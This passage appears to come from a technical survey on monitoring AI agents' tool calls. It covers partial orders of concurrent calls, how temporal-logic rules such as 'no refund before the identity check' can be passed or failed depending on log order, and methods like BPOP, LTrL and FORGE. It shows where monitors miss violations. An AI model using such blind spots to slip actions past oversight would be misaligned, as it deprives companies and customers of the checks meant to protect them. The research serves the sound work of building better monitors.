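Mazurkiewicz's relation holds between actions, so the first step is to decide what counts as an action. If an action is just the name of the tool, which is the simplest choice, Ana's and Ben's refunds are both `issue_refund`. No action is independent of itself, so the trace would always order the two refunds, even though nothing in the run established that order.

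Including the arguments in the action solves part of the problem, because a refund to Ana and a refund to Ben are then different actions. But it doesn't account for the shop's balance. The first two rows of the table contain the same calls with the same arguments, yet the calls are independent in one row and dependent in the other. To be safe, a fixed relation has to treat them as dependent in both, which rules out some harmless parallelism.

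*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* likewise describes commutativity (giving the same outcome in either order) as a property of a pair of operations that often depends on the state. The paper adds that rules given to one agent can't establish that two operations commute, because other agents may use the same resource. A tool that relies on a language model may also return different results even when the order stays the same, so running two calls in both orders is not a conclusive test.

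Tool providers publish little information that helps determine whether two calls are independent. The paper includes a census of 98,291 tools from the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools. The protocol lets providers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or open to the outside world. About 74% of the tools carry at least one of these hints, but a single publisher accounts for 45% of all the tools, and the figure drops to 52.8% when that publisher is excluded. Calls to two tools that really are read-only can safely run in either order, but the hints don't show whether any other pair of calls can.

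### Declaring what each tool reads and writes

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office and a simulated shop in which every tool declares its effects. A tool is pure (it only computes), or it reads, writes or makes an irreversible change. Its footprint lists the resources it reads and writes, as patterns over its arguments. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning every event. If an argument isn't known yet, the pattern covers all its possible values.

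Two calls conflict if one writes a resource that the other reads or writes. For example, updates to events 7 and 9 don't conflict with each other, but each conflicts with a search of all events. The software that runs a batch builds a graph from these conflicts and from arguments that refer to earlier results. It then runs the calls in levels, starting each level when the previous one finishes, so each level takes as long as its slowest call.

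If `issue_refund` declares that it writes the shop's balance, the footprint method cautiously treats Ana's and Ben's refunds as conflicting, however much money there is. But it treats them as independent if the declaration omits the balance, even when the account is nearly empty, so its safety depends on complete declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote both the tools and their declarations, so the experiments don't show how often providers of real tools would leave something out.

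The same declarations let an optimizer remove, merge or reorder calls in wasteful runs. On the test tasks, the wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls and the best plans averaged 2.11, and the optimizer always matched the best plan's number of calls. It accepted a change only if replaying the run gave the same final state and no new errors. But a replay tests only one starting state, so a change could pass when a shop has 500 euros and fail when it has 100. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that they didn't prove the changes safe for all states.

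Footprints also cover only the data that calls read and write, not the order that a policy requires. The identity check reads Ana's identity record and the refund writes her payment record, so the two calls don't conflict and could run in the same level. A company that wants the check to run first has to add that requirement separately. The simulated world does this for one policy by allowing an irreversible call only in a turn that follows the user's confirmation.

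### Asking models to judge the dependencies

Most existing tools have no footprints, so Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, used language models to identify dependencies between tools in a library of 50,011. They first shortlisted pairs whose inputs, outputs and descriptions seemed compatible. Three models then judged each pair, and a fourth broke ties. In a hard dependency, the later tool needs a value or state that only the earlier one can provide. For example, an agent has to create a document before adding a table to it. In a soft dependency, the tools often appear in a certain order but don't have to.

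The models made 3,366,913 judgments, which yielded 43,087 hard and 104,416 soft dependencies. There are about 1.25 billion possible pairs, so the models judged at most 0.3% of them. For the rest, a missing dependency means only that the pair wasn't shortlisted. The graph also contains 5,258 pairs with dependencies in both directions, so it isn't a partial order. The agent uses it as a source of possible constraints when planning a particular task.

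The judges are instructed to decide whether one tool needs another, not whether the order of the calls changes the outcome. Under these instructions, a refund and a lookup of Ana's total refunds would have no hard dependency because neither needs the other, but the lookup returns a different number depending on which comes first. The labels also apply to pairs of tools, so two refunds get the same label whether the account they're paid from is full or nearly empty.

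Yue and colleagues used the graph to reward an agent in training for sensible plans. Without this reward, success fell by 5.1 percentage points on one benchmark and by 6 on another, and the agent took slightly fewer turns. They suggest that the agent had started issuing dependent calls too early. The graph therefore seems to contain useful information, but this doesn't show how many of its labels are right. The paper's comparison with human judgments, on 100 runs, tests a different model judge, which scored the agent's final answers. During training, a language model simulated the tools from their documentation and each call's arguments, so a missed dependency on shared state might never have caused a visible error.

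### Inferring the order from successful runs

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each task has a hidden partial order of necessary steps, and that every log of a successful run is one linearization of that order, perhaps with a few errors. Its method, BPOP, looks for partial orders that would make the observed logs likely.

To calculate this, BPOP models how an agent chooses its next action. The actions whose prerequisites are complete form the frontier. The agent usually picks from the frontier, favouring actions that unlock more of the remaining work. An action with *S* remaining successors gets the weight (1 + *S*)^β, where β sets the strength of this preference. In the running example, the frontier at the start contains the check *v* and the refund *r*. The refund has one successor, the email, and the check has none, so with β = 1 their weights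 are 2 and 1, and the agent starts with the refund two times out of three. The model also includes a small probability that the agent picks any remaining action, to allow for errors in the log.

This model is a simplification, but it avoids counting linearizations. Li and colleagues estimate that a rival method that counts them would need more than 1,000 hours for a 22-task workflow that BPOP handled in about two hours. BPOP outputs a probability for each possible before-pair. By default it keeps a pair if the probability is at least a third, because an unnecessary constraint only adds time, while a missing one can make a run fail.

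BPOP's accuracy depends heavily on how varied the logs are. Li and colleagues measure this by coverage, the share of truly unordered pairs that appear in both orders somewhere in the logs. They tested BPOP on six cloud set-up tasks for which experts had specified the correct partial orders. The F1 score, which is 1 only if the method finds every direct link and adds no false ones, was 0.33 at 60% coverage, 0.41 at 80% and 0.87 at 90%. To control the coverage, they generated the logs from the correct partial orders, so the scores measure BPOP's performance when its main assumption is true. On a 41-task genomics workflow, also with generated logs, BPOP found 44 of the 48 links and added 20 false ones.

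However good the statistics are, successful logs alone can't show whether an order is necessary or just a habit. If every log has the check before the refund, the payment service may require that order, or the models may just tend to use it. Li and colleagues recognize this and collect logs from several models, with 54 model-written logs in total and an average of nine per task. If two calls can run in either order and agents use the rarer order one time in ten, nine independent logs will all miss that order 39% of the time, and logs from models that share a habit would miss it more often.

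Even a pair that appears in both orders may not be independent. Logs from months when the shop's account had plenty of money would show Ana's and Ben's refunds succeeding in both orders. The conflict appears only when a refund fails, and BPOP doesn't use logs of failed runs. A successful run also doesn't have to comply with company policy, which may be stricter than the software. If some agents refunded customers before checking them and the payments went through, BPOP would have evidence that *v* and *r* can run in either order, even if the company requires the check first.

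An inferred order can also mislead someone who uses it to interpret an old log. Li and colleagues describe an unnecessary constraint as a safe error, which is true for planning because the software will enforce the constraint and lose only some speed. But suppose BPOP infers that checks precede refunds, and an auditor applies this to a run in which the agent sent both at once. The auditor would conclude that the check came first, although nothing in that run made the refund wait for the check.

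## When a verdict depends on the order chosen for the log

If an agent sends two calls at once, the verdict on a temporal rule may depend on which call comes first in the log. Checking the rule on every linearization shows whether it does.

In the running example, the partial order requires only that the refund *r* come before the email *e*, so the identity check *v* can come before both, between them, or after both.

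| Rule | *v r e* | *r v e* | *r e v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund before the check | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| 2. Every refund is eventually followed by an email | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 3. At most one refund | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 4. The email is the very next event after the refund | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

Rules 2 and 3 get the same verdict in either order. Rule 1 holds only if the check comes first. Rule 4, which is about refunds and emails, fails if the background check falls between the refund and the email, even though those two stay in the same order and the check has nothing to do with the email.

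A rule is order-invariant, or trace-consistent in Leucker's terms, if it has the same verdict on all equivalent linearizations. This depends on the independence relation as well as on the rule. Rule 2 is order-invariant if the refund and the email depend on each other. It wouldn't be if they were independent, because *r e* and *e r* would then be equivalent, and the rule holds on *r e* but fails on *e r*.

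A rule that isn't invariant can still have a clear verdict on a particular run. If the agent waits for the check's result before issuing the refund, *v r e* is the only linearization, and rule 1 holds.

### Which rules can depend on the order

For two events that each occur once, "*a* before *b*" holds in every linearization if and only if the partial order puts *a* before *b*. The "if" direction follows because a linearization keeps every ordering that the partial order fixes.

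For the other direction, suppose the partial order doesn't put *a* before *b*. We can build a linearization by listing the events that must come before *b*, then *b*, then everything else, with the first and last groups each in an order the partial order allows. This order is valid because any event that must precede one of *b*'s predecessors must also precede *b*, so it is already in the first group. Since *a* isn't one of *b*'s predecessors, it comes after *b* in this list, and "*a* before *b*" fails.

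In the running example, neither of the other two calls has to come before the refund, so the construction puts *r* first. One order it can produce is *r v e*, which violates rule 1.

The same construction works when events repeat. A rule that forbids *b* before the first *a* holds in every linearization exactly when each *b* has at least one *a* among its predecessors. For the rule "every *a* is eventually followed by a *b*", the construction puts an *a* and its successors at the end of the list instead. This rule holds in every linearization exactly when each *a* has a *b* among its successors.

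| Rule form | Order-invariant? | Holds in every linearization exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: F *a* | Always | *a* occurs |
| Absence: G ¬*a* | Always | *a* doesn't occur |
| Count: at most *n* occurrences of *a* | Always | *a* occurs at most *n* times |
| Response: G(*a* → F *b*) | Only if the relevant pairs are ordered | Each *a* has a *b* among its successors |
| Precedence: ¬*b* W *a* | Only if the relevant pairs are ordered | Each *b* has an *a* among its predecessors |
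| Next: G(*a* → X *b*), with one *a* and one *b* | Only if the relevant pairs are ordered | *a* precedes *b*, and every other event precedes *a* or follows *b* |
| Never two calls open at once | Only if the relevant pairs are ordered | For any two calls, one ends before the other starts |

The first three forms depend only on which events occurred and how often, which is the same in every linearization. Combinations of such rules using "and", "or" and "not" are also invariant. But a rule that counts events may not be invariant if it refers to another event, as in "at most one refund before the check".

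The "next" form is the most fragile because its relevant pairs include every other event in the log, so adding a harmless parallel lookup to a run can change the verdict.

The last form needs separate entries for the start and end of each call, since a log with one entry per call can't show an overlap. If one process records all the starts and ends, their order is fixed and the verdict is clear. If two agents each record their own calls, one agent's events may be concurrent with the other's, in which case the calls overlap in some linearizations but not in others.

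### Three ways to read a rule on a partial order

If the linearizations give different verdicts, a monitor can apply the rule only to the logged order, require it to hold in every linearization, or require it to hold in at least one. Suppose the agent sends the check and the refund together, and the monitor must apply rule 1.

| What the monitor does | If the check took effect first | If the refund took effect first |
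|---|---|---|
| Uses the log, which lists *v* first | Passes the run | Passes it (missed violation) |
| Uses the log, which lists *r* first | Flags the run (false alarm) | Flags it |
| Requires the rule in every linearization | Flags the run (false alarm) | Flags it |
| Requires the rule in at least one linearization | Passes the run | Passes it (missed violation) |

Checking only the logged order can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and the verdict doesn't show which risk applies. If the partial order fixes only pairs that really occurred in that order, the actual order is always one of its linearizations. Requiring every linearization to satisfy the rule therefore never misses a violation, but it flags every run in which the two calls were concurrent. Requiring at least one linearization to satisfy the rule never raises a false alarm, but it lets all of those runs through.

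Cooper and Marzullo's *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (1991) draws a similar distinction for debugging distributed systems. Its conditions describe the state of the whole system at one moment. A condition "possibly" held if some execution consistent with the observations passes through a state where it is true, and "definitely" held if every such execution does. Marzullo and Neiger's *Detection of Global State Predicates* uses the same two readings because a monitor inside a distributed system can't observe the system's execution as a total order.

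To apply this to rule 1, let the condition be "the refund has taken effect and the check has not". The run can pass through six states, depending on which calls have taken effect: none, *v*, *r*, *v* and *r*, *r* and *e*, or all three. The condition is true in two of them, the state with only *r* and the state with only *r* and *e*. The orders *r v e* and *r e v* each pass through at least one of these two states, while *v r e* avoids both, so the violation is possible but not definite. In general, rule 1 holds in every linearization if its violation isn't possible, and in at least one if its violation isn't definite.

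The better reading depends on the purpose of the verdict. Cooper and Marzullo argue that if an error state is possible, the program almost certainly has a bug, even if this execution avoided that state. A developer testing an agent would want to know about a refund that could have gone out too early, so the false alarms in the table are useful. They are less useful to an auditor who has to decide whether a particular customer got money before the check. A monitor that must prevent violations practically has to require the rule to hold in every linearization, because it can't rely on the calls taking effect in the right order.

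A monitor can also use both readings and return "satisfied" if the rule holds in every linearization, "violated" if it holds in none, and "undetermined" otherwise. Unlike "not yet decided", "undetermined" can remain after the session ends. With these verdicts, a monitor can't always calculate the verdict on a compound rule from the verdicts on its parts. In the running example, "the check came before the refund" and "the refund came before the check" are both undetermined, but "one of them came first" is satisfied because it holds in every linearization.

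### Logging a parallel batch as one step

A log could avoid choosing an order by putting a parallel batch at a single position, which the temporal logic allows. Suppose position 0 contains both *v* and *r*, and position 1 contains *e*. Here are three ways to write the rule that the check must come before the refund.

| Formula | Meaning | On *v r e* | On {*v*, *r*} *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*r* W *v* | No refund until the check | Satisfied | Satisfied |
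| G(*r* → O *v*) | Every refund has a check now or earlier | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| G(*r* → Y O *v*) | Every refund has a check strictly earlier | Satisfied | Violated |

The first formula passes because it forbids refunds only before the first check, and no position comes before position 0. The second passes because "once" includes the present position. The third fails because position 0 has no previous position. If each position holds one event, the check and the refund can't share a position, so the three formulas always agree.

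The single step therefore only moves the choice of reading into the formula, where the author may not notice it. The first two formulas pass any batch that contains a check and a refund, as does a monitor that requires only one linearization to pass. The third fails such a batch, as does a monitor that requires every linearization to pass. The reverse of rule 1, ¬*v* W *r*, also passes, so this log satisfies both "no refund until the check" and "no check until the refund".

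A single step can hide other problems too. If the agent sends two identical refunds in one batch, *r* is true at that position, so rule 3 counts only one refund. Rule 4 passes on {*v*, *r*} *e* but fails on *r v e*, which may have been the real order. The step also puts the check before the email, which is correct only if the software waited for the check before sending the email, and in the running example it didn't.

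Metric first-order temporal logic, which adds data and time limits to the operators used here, already allows a single step to contain several events. *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, by Basin, Gras and colleagues, describes a version in which each time point has a timestamp and a set of concurrent events. Different time points may share a timestamp. "Once" includes the present, so when one event requires another, the required event can be in the same set.

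One of their examples is a policy that a service may process a medical record only if the user has authorization for it. The first time point contains authorizations for records 1, 2 and 3 and requests to process records 3 and 4. The monitor reports a violation only for record 4. Record 3 passes, although its authorization and processing share a time point and nothing shows which came first.

Kekatos and colleagues use this logic for agent logs but give each relevant event its own time point. In one recorded attack, the approval is at time point 309 and the deletion at 310, so the log satisfies the rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval. Because no two events share a time point, it makes no difference whether the rule says "once" or "strictly earlier". The benchmarks have no real timestamps, so the numbering follows the order of calls in the log. If an agent sent an approval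 request and a deletion in one turn, the verdict would depend on which call the log listed first.

When events can have equal timestamps, Basin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by allowing only rules written in a fragment of the logic where the order of those events can't affect the verdict. The problem also arises in large conventional systems. In *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems*, Basin, Harvan and colleagues say the main challenge in monitoring an application that produces millions of log entries per day is that simultaneous actions can be ordered in different ways.

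### Whether the verdict is a fact about the run

Suppose an agent sends *v* and *r* at once, and a monitor reports that rule 1 held because the log lists *v* first. There is a strong argument that this verdict isn't a fact about the run. The rule concerns effects, namely whether the money went out before the company had checked the customer, and nothing in the record besides the order of the entries shows which happened first. If the logging software had written the two entries the other way round, the same run would have received the opposite verdict.

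Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues argue that when log analysis assumes a totally ordered log, a concurrent system's log must either exclude concurrency or capture one particular interleaving.

Cooper and Marzullo write that an omniscient observer with a global clock would see concurrent events in some total order. If each call takes effect at a single instant, then the refund either came first or didn't, and the monitor's verdict may be true. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the log gives no good reason to believe the verdict. That is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the verdict as evidence.

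Even if the order is known, it may not be what the company cares about. Suppose the check happened to finish half a second before the refund. The refund would have gone out whatever the check found, so the check gave the company no protection. Soueidi and Falcone (2024), in *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring*, discuss a similar case in ordinary programs. An action and its log entry are separate steps, so another thread can act and write its entry in between. A lock around each action and its entry makes the log match the order in which the actions happened. But if the rule concerns concurrent actions, the verdict can still change from run to run, depending on how the threads are scheduled. Soueidi and Falcone consider such a verdict correct but want the monitor to warn the user.

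A better objection is that timestamps may provide the evidence the argument assumes is missing. If every clock is within ε of the true time, a gap of more than 2ε between two timestamps settles the order. Scott Stoller uses approximately synchronized clocks to define when one event "definitely occurred before" another and when it "possibly occurred before" it, and builds versions of "possibly" and "definitely" on these relations. Momtaz, Abbas and Bonakdarpour (2023), in *Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems*, also check temporal rules using a guaranteed bound on the drift between clocks. According to *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*, such methods take less work than those based on happens-before, under reasonable assumptions.

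This objection holds for any pair of calls that the timestamps separate, and a monitor can add that pair to the partial order. But the timestamps must record when the calls took effect, and the agent's software usually records only when it sent a request or received a result. Basin and colleagues also warn that clocks are rarely accurate and fine-grained enough to order everything in systems that produce observations at high rates. Agents usually make calls much more slowly, so not knowing when the calls took effect is probably the bigger obstacle for them.

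The rule's author may also have meant the issue order, the order in which the agent made its calls. If a company wants to know whether its agent follows the procedure, rule 1 concerns the agent's requests, and the speed of the identity service is irrelevant. A log in issue order then gives a verdict on the run itself. But when the model writes two calls in one turn, their order may not reflect any intention, since Anthropic's interface doesn't prescribe an execution order.

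Rule writers can avoid this ambiguity by naming the events they mean. In the running example, the agent issued the check before it issued the refund, so "no issue(*r*) before issue(*v*)" holds in every linearization, but "no effect(*r*) before effect(*v*)" is undetermined. Both are reasonable versions of rule 1, and a log with one entry per call can't distinguish them.

### Testing a rule before using it

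Peled, Wilke and Wolper (1997), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Checking Closure Properties of Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a test for order-invariance that doesn't need a log. The test only has to check whether swapping two neighbouring independent events can change a rule's verdict. If a rule has different verdicts on two equivalent sequences, a chain of these swaps leads from one sequence to the other, so the verdict must change at one of the swaps.

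For finite sequences, the test combines three automata that read a pair of sequences side by side. One accepts the pair if the sequences differ by one allowed swap, another if the first sequence satisfies the rule, and the last if the second sequence violates it. The rule is invariant if no pair passes all three.

If the rule is a deterministic automaton, the test takes time proportional to the square of the automaton's size. For nondeterministic automata and temporal formulas, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Checking whether a temporal formula can be satisfied is just as hard, but both checks are manageable for rules as short as the four here.

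A simplified version is easy to do by hand. The automaton for rule 1 has three states: waiting, checked and violated. From waiting, *v r* leads to checked and *r v* leads to violated, so the order of the check and the refund matters. Soueidi and Falcone's algorithm compares both orders of every pair of events, starting from every state. For the example rules, it would find that order matters for these pairs.

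| Rule | Pairs whose order matters |
|---|---|
| 1. No refund before the check | Check and refund |
| 2. Every refund is eventually followed by an email | Refund and email |
| 3. At most one refund | None |
| 4. The email is the very next event after the refund | All three pairs |

The running example fixes only the order of the refund and the email. That order is enough to decide rules 2 and 3 but not rules 1 and 4, which matches the verdicts on the three linearizations.

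If a rule isn't invariant, the test by Peled and colleagues returns a pair of actions whose order can change the verdict. They designed the test for model checkers, programs that search the possible runs of a system and save time by trying only some orders of independent actions. They mark the pair as dependent, so that the model checker tries both orders, and repeat the test until the rule is invariant.

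This remedy doesn't work for a single log. If we mark the check and the refund as dependent, the log *v r e* has only one linearization, so rule 1 seems to hold in every possible order. But the refund still didn't wait for the check, and the order of the entries is still accidental. For an agent, the test is better understood as returning a pair whose order the runtime needs to enforce or the log needs to record.

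Leucker argues that rules shouldn't depend on the interleaving, and recommends a logic in which every formula is order-invariant. This suits rules 2 and 3. Rule 1 is harder to give up, since a company has good reason to forbid refunds before identity checks, even if its agent's software treats the two calls as independent.

### Checking all the orders of one run

A monitor can check all linearizations without listing them. Ang and Mathur (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages*, describe a method that Bertoni, Mauri and Sabadini proposed in 1989. The method considers every set of events that could have happened by some point in the run, meaning every set that contains all the predecessors of its members. It starts with the empty set and adds one event at a time, recording for each set the states the rule's automaton could have reached.

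| Events so far | Possible states of the automaton |
|---|---|
| None | Waiting |
| *v* | Checked |
| *r* | Violated |
| *v* and *r* | Checked or violated |
| *r* and *e* | Violated |
| *v*, *r* and *e* | Checked or violated |

The last row contains both outcomes, so rule 1 holds in some linearizations and fails in others. The six rows are also the six states of the system in Cooper and Marzullo's analysis.

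This method needs far fewer steps than listing every linearization. The earlier example of three turns of four parallel calls has 46 such sets and 13,824 linearizations. Without the barriers between turns, it has 4,096 sets and 479,001,600 linearizations.

Ang and Mathur use the term predictive monitoring for checking whether some equivalent order of an observed run belongs to a given set of sequences, such as those that violate a rule. For a run of *n* events, the 1989 method takes time of order *n*^α, where α is the width of the alphabet, the largest number of actions that are all independent of one another. Ang and Mathur prove that no algorithm can lower this exponent for all rules, even if the rules are limited to those that finite-trace temporal logic can define. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture. An ordinary monitor, by contrast,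 reads the log once and uses a fixed amount of memory.

The difference matters for software that produces millions of events, but much less for a typical agent session. With 200 calls and a width of five, *n*^α is 320 billion. But if the agent makes its 200 calls in batches of five and waits for each batch to finish, there are only 1,241 sets to consider.

Ang and Mathur also found that a monitor can determine in linear time and constant memory whether any linearization belongs to a pattern language. A pattern language contains every sequence in which certain events occur in a certain order, with anything before, between or after them. "A refund and later a check" is a pattern, as is "a refund and later another refund". If the check and the refund each occur once, a monitor can search for the first pattern to determine whether any linearization violates rule 1.

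Patterns can't express that something is missing, because the class of patterns isn't closed under complement. So no pattern can describe a refund with no later email, or a refund in a run with no check. For these rules, a monitor can use the tests from the table of rule forms to look for an email among the refund's successors or a check among its predecessors. A later paper, *Predictive Monitoring with Strong Trace Prefixes* (Ang and Mathur, 2024), also considers orders that leave out some observed events, which reveals more violations.

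Ang and Mathur aim to find bugs that a program could show in another run, even if the observed run was fine. They keep the order of conflicting reads and writes so that the program would make the same choices in the new order. A language model may choose differently even with the same context. So for an agent, a linearization that violates the rule is good evidence that the recorded run may have broken it, but weaker evidence about what the agent will do next time.

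Soueidi and Falcone take a more cautious approach, which is to use an ordinary automaton only if the log has enough order for it. They require three things:

- The rule is monitorable, meaning that every prefix has some continuation on which the monitor reaches a final verdict.
- The trace is sound, meaning that it contains only events that occurred and orders two events only if the execution did.
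- The trace has the necessary order, meaning that it orders every pair of events whose order matters to the automaton.

If these conditions hold, the monitor can read any linearization. A plain log of a parallel batch fails the second condition because it orders calls that the execution left unordered. Even if a partial order replaces the log, the running example lacks the order that rules 1 and 4 need. Rule 2 has the order it needs but fails the first condition, since another refund or email can always change its status while the session is running. A check after the session ends can still give a reliable verdict on rule 2.

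Soueidi and Falcone built a tool that tests the third condition while a Java program runs and warns the monitor if an order is missing. The developer can then make the program perform the actions in a fixed order, or leave them concurrent and accept inconsistent verdicts. If a rule requires a resource to be requested before it is granted, and the request and the grant are concurrent, Soueidi and Falcone think a sound monitor should report a violation. An arbitrary linearization with the request first would hide that violation.

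The third condition can also produce unnecessary warnings. Suppose the agent checks the customer's identity, waits for the result, and then sends the refund together with a second check. The condition fails because the second check is concurrent with the refund and the result of the automaton for rule 1 can depend on the order of checks and refunds. But rule 1 holds in every linearization, because the first check always precedes the refund.

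## Writing rules on the partial order itself

The methods described so far check whether reordering the log could change the verdict of a rule about sequences. A rule can instead refer to the partial order directly, so that the order of the log never matters. Temporal logics for partial orders keep operators such as "next" and "until" but evaluate them on sets of events. In other systems, a run is treated as a graph and rules are database queries over it.

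### Temporal logic on configurations

Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz (1996), in *An Expressively Complete Linear Time Temporal Logic for Mazurkiewicz Traces*, introduced LTrL, the logic that Leucker recommends. An ordinary temporal formula is true or false at a position in a sequence. An LTrL formula is true or false at a configuration, which is a set of events that contains all the predecessors of its members. The running example has six, the same sets that the 1989 method goes through:

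```
 ∅   ──r──▶  {r}    ──e──▶  {r,e}
 │            │               │
 v            v               v
 ▼            ▼               ▼
{v}  ──r──▶  {v,r}  ──e──▶  {v,r,e}
```

Each arrow adds one event, and the three paths from ∅ to {*v*, *r*, *e*} are the three linearizations. LTrL has two temporal operators:

- ⟨*a*⟩φ ("next *a*") holds at a configuration *c* if adding an event *a* to *c* gives a configuration where φ holds.
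- φ U ψ ("until") holds at *c* if some configuration *c*′ that contains *c* satisfies ψ, and φ holds at every configuration *c*″ with *c* ⊆ *c*″ ⊂ *c*′.

F φ is short for tt U φ, where tt is the formula that is always true, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. F φ means that φ holds at some configuration the run could still pass through, much like Cooper and Marzullo's "possibly". G φ means that φ holds at every such configuration. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at ∅.

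For example, F⟨*r*⟩F⟨*v*⟩tt means that a refund can happen while a check is still to come. We can evaluate it from the inside out.

| Configuration | ⟨*v*⟩tt | F⟨*v*⟩tt | ⟨*r*⟩F⟨*v*⟩tt | F⟨*r*⟩F⟨*v*⟩tt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | True | True | True | True |
| {*v*} | False | False | False | False |
| {*r*} | True | True | False | False |
| {*v*, *r*} | False | False | False | False |
| {*r*, *e*} | True | True | False | False |
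| {*v*, *r*, *e*} | False | False | False | False |

The formula holds at ∅, so the refund could have come before the check. Its negation, ¬F⟨*r*⟩F⟨*v*⟩tt, is a strict version of rule 1 for runs with exactly one check, and the running example violates it.

Rule 4, which requires the email to be the next event after the refund, works better in LTrL. We can write it as G(⟨*r*⟩tt → ⟨*r*⟩⟨*e*⟩tt), which means that whenever a refund can happen, an email can come directly after it. The formula holds at all six configurations. The background check no longer breaks the rule when it is logged between the refund and the email, but a check that the email had to wait for would still break it.

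Equivalent linearizations satisfy the same LTrL formulas, because a formula's truth depends only on the configurations and the arrows between them, and equivalent linearizations are paths through the same diagram. For instance, ⟨*v*⟩⟨*r*⟩tt and ⟨*r*⟩⟨*v*⟩tt both hold at ∅, since both orders lead from ∅ to {*v*, *r*}.

This restriction costs no expressive power for order-invariant rules. Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz proved that LTrL can express exactly the order-invariant rules of ordinary temporal logic. They also proved that it is as expressive as first-order logic over traces, in which formulas can say what kind of event *x* is, say that *x* comes before *y*, and use "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Their version of LTrL had an extra operator for looking back one step. As Walukiewicz (2005), in *Difficult configurations*, notes, Volker Diekert and Paul Gastin later proved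 that the logic is just as expressive without it. In first-order logic, rule 1 is

∀*x* (refund(*x*) → ∃*y* (check(*y*) ∧ *y* < *x*)),

so some LTrL formula expresses it for any number of checks.

### Which events the log must include

LTrL gets its partial order from a fixed independence relation between actions. If the only actions are *v*, *r* and *e*, and *v* is independent of the other two, then a check and a refund are concurrent in every run that contains both. The strict version of rule 1 then forbids all such runs, even if the agent waited for the check.

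To make waiting visible, the log needs the agent's own events as well. The agent's events all happen in one process, so we can declare them dependent on one another. If the agent waits, the log contains the chain

effect(*v*) → return(*v*) → issue(*r*) → effect(*r*),

and the check comes first in every linearization. If the agent doesn't wait, the chain is missing and the two effects are concurrent. Each action should also include the call's identifier, so that separate refunds don't depend on each other just because they use the same tool.

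### A monitor that gives equivalent logs the same verdict

Leucker's monitor for LTrL reads a log one event at a time. It reports "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the log satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "not yet decided" otherwise. Building it takes five steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation. A Büchi automaton reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it can visit an accepting state infinitely often. The first automaton accepts every linearization of every run that satisfies the formula, and the other does the same for runs that violate it.
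2. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any sequence if it started there.
3. Turn both into automata that read finite logs, and make a state accepting if it passed the check in step 2. The first now accepts a log if some continuation satisfies the formula, and the other accepts it if some continuation violates the formula.
4. Make both automata deterministic, by letting each new state stand for a set of states that the old automaton could be in.
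5. Combine them into one machine that runs both side by side, and merge states that behave identically. The machine reports "violated" if the automaton for the formula rejects the log, "satisfied" if the automaton for the negation rejects it, and "not yet decided" if both accept.

Leucker proves that equivalent logs get the same verdict, because they contain the same partial order and so adding the same continuation to each gives the same run. With the simple alphabet of *v*, *r* and *e*, an ordinary monitor for rule 1 returns "satisfied" after *v r* and "violated" after *r v*. Leucker's monitor for the strict formula returns "violated" after both.

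The definition uses infinite continuations, but agent sessions end, so a monitor for agents would also need to check rules such as rule 2 at the end of the session.

The monitor for an LTrL formula can be non-elementary in the size of the formula, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its size. For ordinary temporal logic, the same construction gives a monitor that is at most doubly exponential. Walukiewicz shows that even deciding whether any run satisfies an LTrL formula has non-elementary complexity, mainly because of nested "until" operators. In his proof, a run consists of two independent sequences that each encode a binary counter. A short formula can compare the two counters because "until" covers configurations that combine different points in the two sequences. Each further level of nesting lets a short formula describe exponentially longer counters.

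These are worst cases, and merging states in step 5 makes the finished monitor as small as possible. With the simple alphabet, the monitor for the strict formula needs only four states: no checks or refunds so far, only checks, only refunds, and both. But Leucker's paper contains no implementation, so it's unclear how large the intermediate automata would be for a realistic set of rules.

Leucker also describes a reviewer's alternative, which is to write an ordinary formula, test it for order-invariance and monitor it in the usual way. The ordinary formula may need to be much longer than an equivalent LTrL formula, but this often won't matter for short rules. For example, a company could require that the agent not issue a refund until the check has returned, written ¬issue(*r*) W return(*v*). Both events belong to the agent and are therefore always ordered, so the rule passes the test and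 an ordinary monitor can check it.

Another way to reduce the computation is to evaluate formulas at single events instead of configurations. *Local LTL with past constants is expressively complete for Mazurkiewicz traces* (Gastin, Mukund and Kumar, 2003) describes such a logic. The logic is as expressive as first-order logic over traces, but deciding whether any run satisfies a formula is in PSPACE, as for ordinary temporal logic. It needs limited operators for looking back, because operators that only look forward cannot distinguish some runs. Rule 1 then resembles its familiar form G(*r* → O *v*), but O ("once") refers to the refund's causal past instead of earlier log entries. Causal Past Logic applies a similar idea to agents.

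### Policies as queries over a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a working monitor that decides whether an agent's next action may run. FORGE stores the run as a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog rule derives the fact on the left of `:-` if all the conditions on the right hold.

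Here is rule 1 in simplified notation, modelled on the paper's rule for actions that need approval:

```
Before(x, y) :- DependsOn(y, x).
Before(x, z) :- Before(x, y), DependsOn(z, y).
Checked(a)   :- ToolResult(c, "check_identity"), Before(c, a).
Deny(a)      :- ToolCall(a, "issue_refund"), not Checked(a).
```

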